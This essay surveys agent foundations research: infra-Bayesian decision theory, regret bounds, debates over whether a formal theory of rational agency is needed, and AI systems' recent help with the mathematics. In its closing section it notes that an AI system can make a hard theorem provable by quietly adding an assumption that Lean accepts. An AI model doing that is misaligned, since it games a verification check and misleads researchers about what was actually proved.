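An agent that assumes the worst may violate Savage's sure-thing principle and may also abandon its plans. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that can illustrate both. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, and bets on red or black for a prize of 1.

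Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its chance is only 1/3 if the urn holds no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. If yellow paid nothing, it would plan to bet on red, which would guarantee a 1/3 chance of winning, while black would guarantee no chance at all. Under the sure-thing principle, the payment for yellow shouldn't matter, because both plans share it.

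Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The simplest way to update is to condition each distribution in the set separately. The chance of red is then at least 1/3, because there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones, but the chance of black could be zero. The agent therefore switches to red. Black was the better plan because fewer black balls would mean more yellow ones, but the agent now ignores the case where the ball is yellow.

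Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps track of that branch. The agent doesn't rescale its probabilities to add up to 1, and it attaches a constant b to each distribution for the value of the branches that it has ruled out. If m is the distribution and L is what the agent observes, the rule is

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the expected utility that m gives to the branches outside L).

If the urn holds y yellow balls, b is y/90 once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. Betting on black is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90 = 2/3 for every y. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black. The last step rescales all the values without changing their order. With a single distribution, the rule gives the same results as ordinary Bayesian updating.

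Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule using different mathematics. Like an updateless agent, an agent that follows the rule has no reason to overrule its later self. But it gives up the separation between beliefs and desires that Savage worked to establish, because to update, it has to know what it would have done in the other branches and how much it would have valued the results.

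### Predictors as part of the worst case

An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes what an agent observes after each action, and has no way to express "the predictor knows my policy". Kosoy and Appel get around this by leaving the prediction completely open and adding that the agent receives infinite utility if the prediction turns out to be false. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the values are then:

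| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent never sees a false prediction, so its experience never contradicts the assumption that a false prediction brings infinite utility. Under that assumption, a false prediction can't be the worst case, so the agent chooses as if the predictor will be right and takes one box. Kosoy admits that the infinite utility began as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later replaced it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum expected utility over an empty set is infinite by convention. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops another version in which probabilities may add up to less than 1.

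The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging. If it pays on tails, the worst case is that Omega predicted this and rewards it on heads. The constant b preserves the value of that reward after the coin has landed. Kosoy says that, in general, an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly will converge to the payoff that updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends aiming for, provided that its prior includes the right hypothesis. Unlike an agent that uses functional decision theory, it doesn't have to be told which other programs run the same function.

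The one restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, is that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates this if the predictor fills the second box only for agents who would take it alone on seeing it full. The predictor can leave that box empty for an agent who would have taken it alone, and because the agent never sees it full, nothing can prove the prediction wrong. The worst case is therefore an empty second box under every policy, so the agent has no reason to choose the policy UDT recommends.

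Kosoy describes two repairs, infinitesimal probabilities and slight random noise in the agent's actions, and finds both "a little hacky". She suggests that pseudocausality may be a reasonable definition of a fair problem. That definition would exclude a case that defenders of UDT regard as central, so her claim that infra-Bayesianism is the first fully formal version of UDT holds only for part of what UDT was meant to cover.

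She also hopes that infra-Bayesian agents will be able to reason about each other without agreeing on an oracle beforehand. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, assuming the worst already gives the best guarantee available. For other games, she expected to prove that the agents end up playing only strategies that make sense against a sensible opponent, but she had not yet proved it.

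### What a regret bound guarantees

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda, which aims to prove how an AI system will behave over time in an environment it doesn't know. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the underlying problem as one of learning among many agents, some of which try to act for others and all of which have only partial information about each other's goals and behaviour.

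The results usually take the form of bounds on regret, but the comparison isn't with the best action in hindsight. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that some action guarantees, given the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − the agent's expected total reward.

A hypothesis is "true" here if its set always contains the distribution the world uses. That distribution may change within the set every round and may depend on everything the agent has done. Suppose that V* is 0.4 and regret is at most 10√T. Over a million rounds, the agent can expect at least 400,000 − 10,000 = 390,000, even if the distributions are chosen adversarially. If several hypotheses are true, the bound applies to the one with the best guarantee.

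This is a modest standard. An agent that earns 0.4 per round has no regret, even if the environment was favorable and another action would have earned 0.8. Appel and Kosoy choose this standard because a stricter one can be impossible to meet. In some multi-step problems, any learner's regret relative to the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the simplest setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and each arm has an unknown credal set. Appel and Kosoy generalise this setting and define a number that roughly measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it still can't tell which hypothesis is true. If this number shrinks quickly enough as the agent's observations become more precise, and the agent can estimate well enough, its regret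 per round tends to zero at a known rate. If the number shrinks too slowly, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

Their estimation method resembles the market in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the forecasts contradict it, and an additional pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. The pessimist is necessary because a hypothesis can be true without being informative. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 would mislead the agent without contradicting the hypothesis.

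With these tools, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for arms whose credal sets follow linear equations. They prove a similar bound for repeated episodes in a world with finitely many states, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. They don't prove that an agent could do the calculations in a reasonable time.

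Kosoy and Pathak give a fast algorithm for one linear case, in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. The agent keeps a region of outcomes that fit what it has seen, and plays the arm with the best worst case inside that region. When the results fall too far outside the region, the agent enlarges it. Each enlargement adds so much volume that only roughly log T are needed, and the agent never has to learn about possibilities that don't arise. Their first version had a regret of about T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

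Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would then also solve a huge family of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. After most of these changes, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

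### An implementation

In May 2026, Manish Aryal and fourteen colleagues described the first working infra-Bayesian learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The learner handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next. It stores only the corners of its set of distributions, each with its constant b, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new corners. In each round it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list, follows the one with the highest value, and updates. When given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

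In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm pays 1 with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8, and the chances may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. Its worst-case regret was lower than the Bayesian agents', but those agents were certain from the start that each chance was at one end of its range. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the result shows only that a bad prior does harm.

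The second, more informative test has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also sometimes costs 1,000. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. The table shows results for agents that always take the action that currently looks best.

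| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2. But when nearly all worlds were safe, caution raised regret considerably. An agent that chooses the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, has a regret of 39.6.

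On Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the other, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. An evidential decision theorist with the same full information would make the same choices, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

### Goals about which computations run

All these agents still care about rewards calculated from their own observations. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which allows agents to have goals about the world. It also addresses an odd feature of agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses have to describe what the agent will see. Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over such an agent's camera. The agent can then form the fairly simple hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, which a physicist would dismiss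 as absurd.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside and specifies how it is connected to the outputs of all possible programs. The agent uses these connections to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for itself in the same way. If, under a hypothesis, the universe would look different depending on what the agent's program does on seeing a red room, then that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

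The agent's goals then concern which programs run and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, wants the universe to run a computation that amounts to a physical world with many paperclips in it. Such an agent can care about things it will never observe, which is progress on a requirement that AIXI and the agents with reflective oracles fail. But it can't distinguish a thing from a perfect simulation of it, or care how many copies of a computation exist.

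The most troubling feature is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. A physicalist agent can want a program to run, but it can never want a program not to run. It can never be sure that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further computations. If the agent disliked a program, the worst case would always be that the program is running, whatever the agent did. So it can't simply want there to be no computation that amounts to a person suffering.

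Kosoy calls the principle the "most controversial" part of the framework and says she doesn't understand it well. An agent can still prefer one output of a program to another. For instance, it could treat a whole society as one computation and want it to go well. That covers some of what people care about, but people also commonly want something not to happen, and a theory of rational agents shouldn't rule that out.

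### Caution, traps and the choice of hypotheses

Assuming the worst can lead an agent to plan only for disasters it can't prevent, such as a meteor strike. The danger arises when the agent has no probability for the meteor and puts "it strikes" and "it doesn't" in the same set. It may then spend all its time saying goodbye to people, because that is the best it can do in the worst case. If the agent instead gives a probability of 5% to the hypothesis "anything may happen", that hypothesis adds the same low value to every option and doesn't affect the choice.

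Kosoy defends assuming the worst case because it gives a provable guarantee that the agent will get at least the value it calculated if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. An agent that averaged over the set would be a Bayesian again, with no guarantee in a world its prior doesn't cover. This is a good reason for a designer who needs guarantees to use the worst case, but a weaker reason to treat pessimism as part of rationality, because an agent may reasonably give up some guaranteed value for a better chance of doing well. The treatment of Newcomb's problem doesn't support pessimism either, because an agent that assumed the best case, and expected infinite punishment if the prediction was false, would make the same choice.

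Traps are as much of a problem here as for the other learning agents. Kosoy explained that guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent can't do anything irreversible, and she treated irreversible mistakes as a separate question. Appel and Kosoy's result for worlds with many states avoids the issue by starting each episode afresh. A cautious agent can avoid a trap that its hypotheses describe, as in the 2026 experiment, but it can't safely discover one that they omit.

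The theory also depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses. A reader of Gelb's essay questions whether learners need hypotheses simpler than themselves. Suppose a learner must find out whether a black box computes the size of a network's largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or of its largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying below the essay accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and considers it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that a learner can handle and that also includes an exact description of the universe.

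That seems right, but infra-Bayesian agents also need a true hypothesis, though it can be incomplete. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing about how well the agent will do. To do well, an agent needs true hypotheses that are specific enough to guide its choices, and sceptics suspect that these would still have to be impossibly detailed. Kosoy expects that a suitable class of hypotheses would contain a useful, simplified description of the real world. The existing theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they assume that the class contains such a description.

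## Whether a theory of rational cognition needs this first

The claim that a theory of rational thinking first needs a formal model of an agent can mean at least three things. One is that nobody could build a highly capable reasoner without such a model. Another is that people could build the reasoner without the model but wouldn't understand it well enough to direct it. A third is that nobody can say what rational thinking is without first saying what an agent believes, wants and does. Evidence against one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

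### Building capable reasoners

Few people defend the claim about building outright, though the philosopher John Pollock came close. In *Rational Cognition*, he observes that an engineer who designs a narrow AI system already knows which answers it should give. As the range of problems widens, the engineer can no longer list the right answers and needs a general account of what makes a decision or a conclusion right. Pollock inferred that many of the more ambitious projects in AI "require a theory of rationality".

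Engineers have since built AI systems without such a theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces today's systems to the transformer, a 2017 neural network design, and to the discovery that larger models trained on more data reliably improve. Engineers then made training cheaper and used people's ratings of answers to turn raw models into useful assistants. From 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning to reasoning, and the models learned on their own to work step by step, backtrack and check their results. Ratings and rewards served the purpose that Pollock had assigned to a general account of right answers.

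The resulting systems are very capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Willison (2026) describes ten more solutions from an early version of OpenAI's Astra model, for less than $2,000 each, to problems whose main results hadn't advanced in at least a decade. To do such work, a system has to judge which unproved statements are promising with limited computing power. Theorists had wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for this kind of reasoning, but the engineers didn't use one.

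This is strong evidence against the claim about building. Older theory helped, since reinforcement learning is a way of increasing expected reward and depends on probability theory. But nobody had to solve the five-and-ten problem or define logical counterfactuals first.

Most of the researchers who work on these problems never claimed that they must be solved before anyone can build a capable system. They argue for the research as a way to gain understanding. Rob Bensinger, explaining MIRI's interest in decision theory, remarked that evolution "built" humans without understanding probability. Demski thought it quite possible to create capable systems "blindly", with enough processing power.

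### Understanding and directing them

Bensinger imagines someone who builds a probabilistic reasoner by trial and error, with no grasp of probability theory. The builder can't tell in advance which designs are promising, predict how a given design will behave, or trace a fault to its cause. Bensinger thinks we are in this position with good reasoning in general, and he cites the puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination as evidence. If the best available theories give bizarre advice in simple cases, we have probably misunderstood something basic about decisions. He doesn't want anyone to program a decision theory into a machine. He thinks the theory would help builders in the way that knowing the law of gravitation helps people build rockets, even though working out the law is a very different task from building a rocket.

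In Soares's argument, f(q) is how good the universe will be if an AI system takes action q, and the system's task is to find a q that makes f(q) large. The system can't calculate f for every q, so its designers need a theory of logical uncertainty to understand the search. They also need a decision theory to define f, because "if the system takes action q" has several meanings, and even a perfect search would find the wrong action if it used the wrong meaning. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the causal and functional meanings favour different actions.

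Yudkowsky thinks a capable system wouldn't correct its own decision theory. A causal decision theorist that improves itself becomes what he calls "Son-of-CDT", not a functional decision theorist. Son-of-CDT still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before the change. It has no reason to regard this as a defect, so the designers would have to choose the better theory themselves.

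When asked which coordination problems were still open, Bensinger gave an example about threats. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each suspect the other of following this rule: cooperate 1% of the time as long as the other player follows the same rule, and otherwise always defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Two players who follow the rule average about 1.03 per round. A player who abandons it faces constant defection and can average at most 1 in the long run. Each therefore has a reason to stick to the rule, although both could be getting 3. The open problem is how agents can avoid such traps without making themselves easy to exploit.

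In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on AI safety research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a sceptical assessment of research on a theory of rational cognition. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory, and he thought basic science has an outstanding record. Even so, he gave only a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build AI systems with the right aims, assuming little other safety research took place. He lowered this to 10% when he allowed for the other research.

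Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real one. He also suspected that any approximation practical to run would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews, along with its own advisers' opinions, suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk. Dewey treated this as evidence against the research. He made an exception for MIRI's decision theory, which he considered good philosophy, because the few people he knew who had seriously studied it thought well of it, although few philosophers had taken it up.

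He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Following Paul Christiano, he argued that such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes. Even with a vague model, it could infer that people don't want to be killed, and a system that started out roughly right would ask its users about the rest.

Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it put together ideas that AI researchers already used. He thought the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better showed what basic theory can do. He also gave the C programming language as an example of a small early choice with lasting consequences. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and decades later this is still a major source of security flaws.

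Dewey was right that advanced systems would resemble the machine learning of his day and would learn from human feedback. That makes his doubts about applying the theory look well founded, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the systems. According to Scientific American, the model only had to be told not to give up to produce the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. That sounds more like trial and error than a theory of how the model reasons. It fits Bensinger's description of the builder, although trial and error worked here.

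Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of machine learning, found Bensinger's reasoning sensible but expected little from it in practice. Updateless decision theory and logical induction did not help explain AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, the leading game-playing systems of the time, and he expected that they would not help explain the first powerful AI either. One reply was that older theories, including causal decision theory and game theory, had strongly influenced how people learned to build such systems. Shah accepted that the new theories might one day have a similar influence, but said this would surprise him if powerful AI came soon. He proposed first building systems not far above human ability, making them safe with ordinary machine learning methods, and having them help with the foundations before anyone builds stronger ones.

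There is now a little evidence that the theory can predict something about real systems. In a comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he correctly predicted that language models, without any extra training, would forecast sequences drawn from AIXI's universal prior reasonably well. He calls the connection very loose. Demski doubts that language models approximate either Solomonoff's predictor or a logical inductor. He pictures them as collections of small circuits, weighted by how well they fit the training data, which would make them far more limited than either. Wyeth's result partly answers Dewey's complaint that such theories predict nothing about real systems, but nobody has yet used it to find or repair a fault.

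### Whether there is a simple theory to find

Richard Ngo raised a doubt that applies to all three claims. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Both are useful concepts, but physicists can define momentum in a short equation, while a biologist would need to describe an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings to work out its fitness. Human and animal minds are messy, he argued, and so are neural networks, the closest copies anyone has made. He called the opposite outlook "realism about rationality". It makes the idea of an ideal decision theory, or of a single correct degree of confidence for any given evidence, seem natural.

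A reader who came to agree with Ngo illustrated the view with matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, and each improvement is much more complicated than the last. If good algorithms get more complex as they get better, a very good reasoner may have no simple description.

Defenders of realism replied that a general theory can be much simpler than its instances. A theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, and biologists have mathematical theories of evolution even though every species has many accidental features. Ngo answered that an abstract theory of evolution doesn't help anyone design a bird. He expected an abstract theory of intelligence to yield conclusions such as "agents with more computing power do better", which are true but of little use for safety. But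 people built engines before they had thermodynamics, so success by trial and error doesn't show that there is no theory to find.

Demski thought Ngo had picked the wrong issue. Whether rationality is like momentum affects what sort of theory to expect, but someone who doubts the comparison can still be confused about how reasoning works and need to resolve that confusion. When Shah pressed him, Demski said he wasn't confident that the research would produce results in time to affect real systems, and that he pursued it more out of pessimism about the alternatives.

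Kosoy is the most confident of these researchers. She holds that there is a simple mathematical theory of agency, as there is of probability and of computational complexity, and that it will explain how agents can have goals about things they don't observe. She justifies her current outline by its simplicity, how well it satisfies natural requirements, and the theorems it makes possible. She wrote that researchers need to complete the theory before they can have strong confidence in any approach to safe AI. Another researcher doubted that anyone could complete it, especially soon. Kosoy explained that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, since it exists and engineers use it to design communication systems. She added that "create" would have been a better word, and the other researcher agreed.

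Her standards for choosing among theories seem reasonable, but they can't establish that agency has a simple theory. Someone who selects for simplicity and provable theorems will get a simple theory with provable theorems, whether or not it describes how good reasoners work. In her framework, these standards led to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never want a computation not to happen.

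Ngo has since changed his mind, and writes in a comment on Altair's essay that he now basically endorses something very close to what he once called rationality realism. But the theory he has in mind is much broader than decision theory. He wants to treat sociology and ethics more like physics, and in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can help with AI alignment, and vice versa. This supports looking for a theory of agency, but it gives no special reason to start with one agent choosing between two boxes.

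### Pollock's order

Pollock also wanted a general theory of rational cognition, but he put decision theory near the end. *Rational Cognition* starts with how an agent forms beliefs, particularly through defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions the agent may withdraw if it learns more. The book's plan then covers causation and induction, and reaches decision-theoretic planning only in the tenth of thirteen chapters.

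Pollock argues that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide what to do. If forming a belief were a decision, the agent would need earlier beliefs to make it, and so on without end. He adds that forming beliefs and making decisions follow different rules. Someone who is told by one trusted friend that it is raining, and by an equally trusted friend that it isn't, should suspend judgement. But a donkey between two equally good bales of hay should pick one at random, because it will starve if it picks neither.

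Pollock compares the rules of rationality to grammar. Speakers know how to use their language without being able to state its rules, and they notice when a sentence is wrong. Pollock thinks people likewise know how to reason, and that what philosophers call intuitions are cases of noticing that reasoning has gone wrong. The theorist collects these judgements and works out rules that would explain them.

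A rule nobody could obey is not a rule of human rationality. Decision theory, as many people understand it, requires an agent to consider every possible act and choose the best. There are infinitely many possible acts, so no real agent can do this. Pollock keeps such theories as descriptions of an ideal target, the conclusions an agent would reach if it could do all the relevant thinking. Theorists of bounded optimality respond to the same difficulty by evaluating programs, while Pollock asks what procedures people already know how to follow.

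He also argued that we should evaluate plans rather than single acts. Buying a train ticket, for example, is worth something only as part of a plan that includes going to the station. Updateless decision theorists also reject evaluating single acts, but they evaluate policies that cover every possible observation. A plan can leave most of the future undecided, so an agent with little memory can store one.

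Human reasoning has quirks that other rational agents needn't share. People readily infer "the street is wet" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained", but have to learn to infer "it didn't rain" from the same conditional and a dry street. A machine with both inferences built in wouldn't be irrational. Pollock therefore asks what any agent would need if it has beliefs, likes or dislikes its situation, and acts to improve it. Designers may want such an agent to survive, to reproduce, or, for a kamikaze robot, to do neither. Defeasible reasoning and long-range planning, among other features, seem to help in every case.

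This is a serious alternative to putting decision theory first, and logical induction gives it some support, because Garrabrant and his colleagues developed a theory of belief without settling how an agent should act. But Pollock's method works best where people agree. He illustrates it with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things first examined before 2000 and to blue things not examined by then. Before 2000, every emerald found to be green was also grue, yet nobody would have concluded that later emeralds would be blue. Everyone shares that judgement, so it refutes the simplest rule of induction. Newcomb's problem has divided people for more than fifty years, so there is no shared judgement to use.

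Pollock could treat such cases as design problems and ask which agent does best, but that brings back the dispute over which consequences to credit to an agent's choice. He also holds that true beliefs are valuable only as far as they help an agent reach its goals, so even his theory of belief depends on an account of practical success. It seems unlikely that a theorist could finish a theory of belief before starting on a theory of choice, or the reverse. The conflict between logical induction and updatelessness also suggests this, since each looks sound on its own and the problem appears only when someone tries to combine them.

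One of Bensinger's readers argued, more radically, that the puzzles aren't about decisions at all. On this view, the idea of a decision is useful only when the world doesn't react to how the agent chooses, so once a predictor reads the agent's program, a designer should compare programs from outside and see which gets better results. This is good advice for an engineer, though it has the same limits as any comparison of earnings in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't help an agent that is itself the program and has to choose.

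### What researchers now say the work is for

Not all researchers in "agent foundations", the field that studies these questions, treat decision theory as central. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair distinguishes researchers who study what an ideal agent should do from those who ask which systems count as agents and those who try to design agents that are safe or limited. He belongs mainly to the second group. He wants a definition of optimisation that would let someone inspect a machine learning system and tell whether it contains an agent. Decision theory has never much interested him, and it doesn't feel important to the questions he wants to answer.

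He says his purpose is to reduce the risk that AI will destroy humanity, and his method is to read mathematics, pace around and try to prove theorems. In the 2025 essay he said he could hardly imagine how an experiment would help, because powerful agents didn't exist yet and he thought existing models didn't show the behaviour he wanted to understand. He compares the work to Turing's on computation, which reached deep results before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

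The longest reply is from an anonymous and highly critical writer, who points out that people and current AI models are both partly agent-like, and that a theory that covers neither is unlikely to be right about the first dangerous machine. The writer also thinks computation may be a rare case of a vague idea with a neat formal definition, so we can learn little about agency from its success. Other readers add that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. Altair answers that he wants to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory to test.

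The critic seems right that existing systems are relevant evidence, and the argument has become stronger since August 2025. Models that can work through research problems for hours are much closer to the agents Altair had in mind than the models of that time were.

### Results from AI systems

AI systems have begun to help with the foundations, as Shah suggested they might. In a March 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one participant reported that AI was good at quick empirical tests but otherwise "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". Later that year, GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound in Kosoy and Pathak's work on infra-Bayesian learning. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post from a project that Ngo mentored, applies game theory to a person's dealings with their own future selves. Its author developed the mathematics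 with substantial help from AI.

*What comes with cheap math* gives the fullest account of such work. Its author spent two months with Anson Berns studying when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another, as a model of when people can trust AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The author felt Claude had passed a tipping point and could keep making progress, but couldn't say whether the work went faster than it would have by hand.

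Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what its English description says. Several times the author found large gaps between the two. An AI system can also make a hard claim provable by adding an assumption, and Lean will accept the result. The author, who had spent a couple of weeks working through the results to understand them, therefore expects impressive mathematics to become a weaker sign that somebody has thought a problem through. The model of trust also leaves out the puzzles that Bensinger began with. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it doesn't cover updatelessness.
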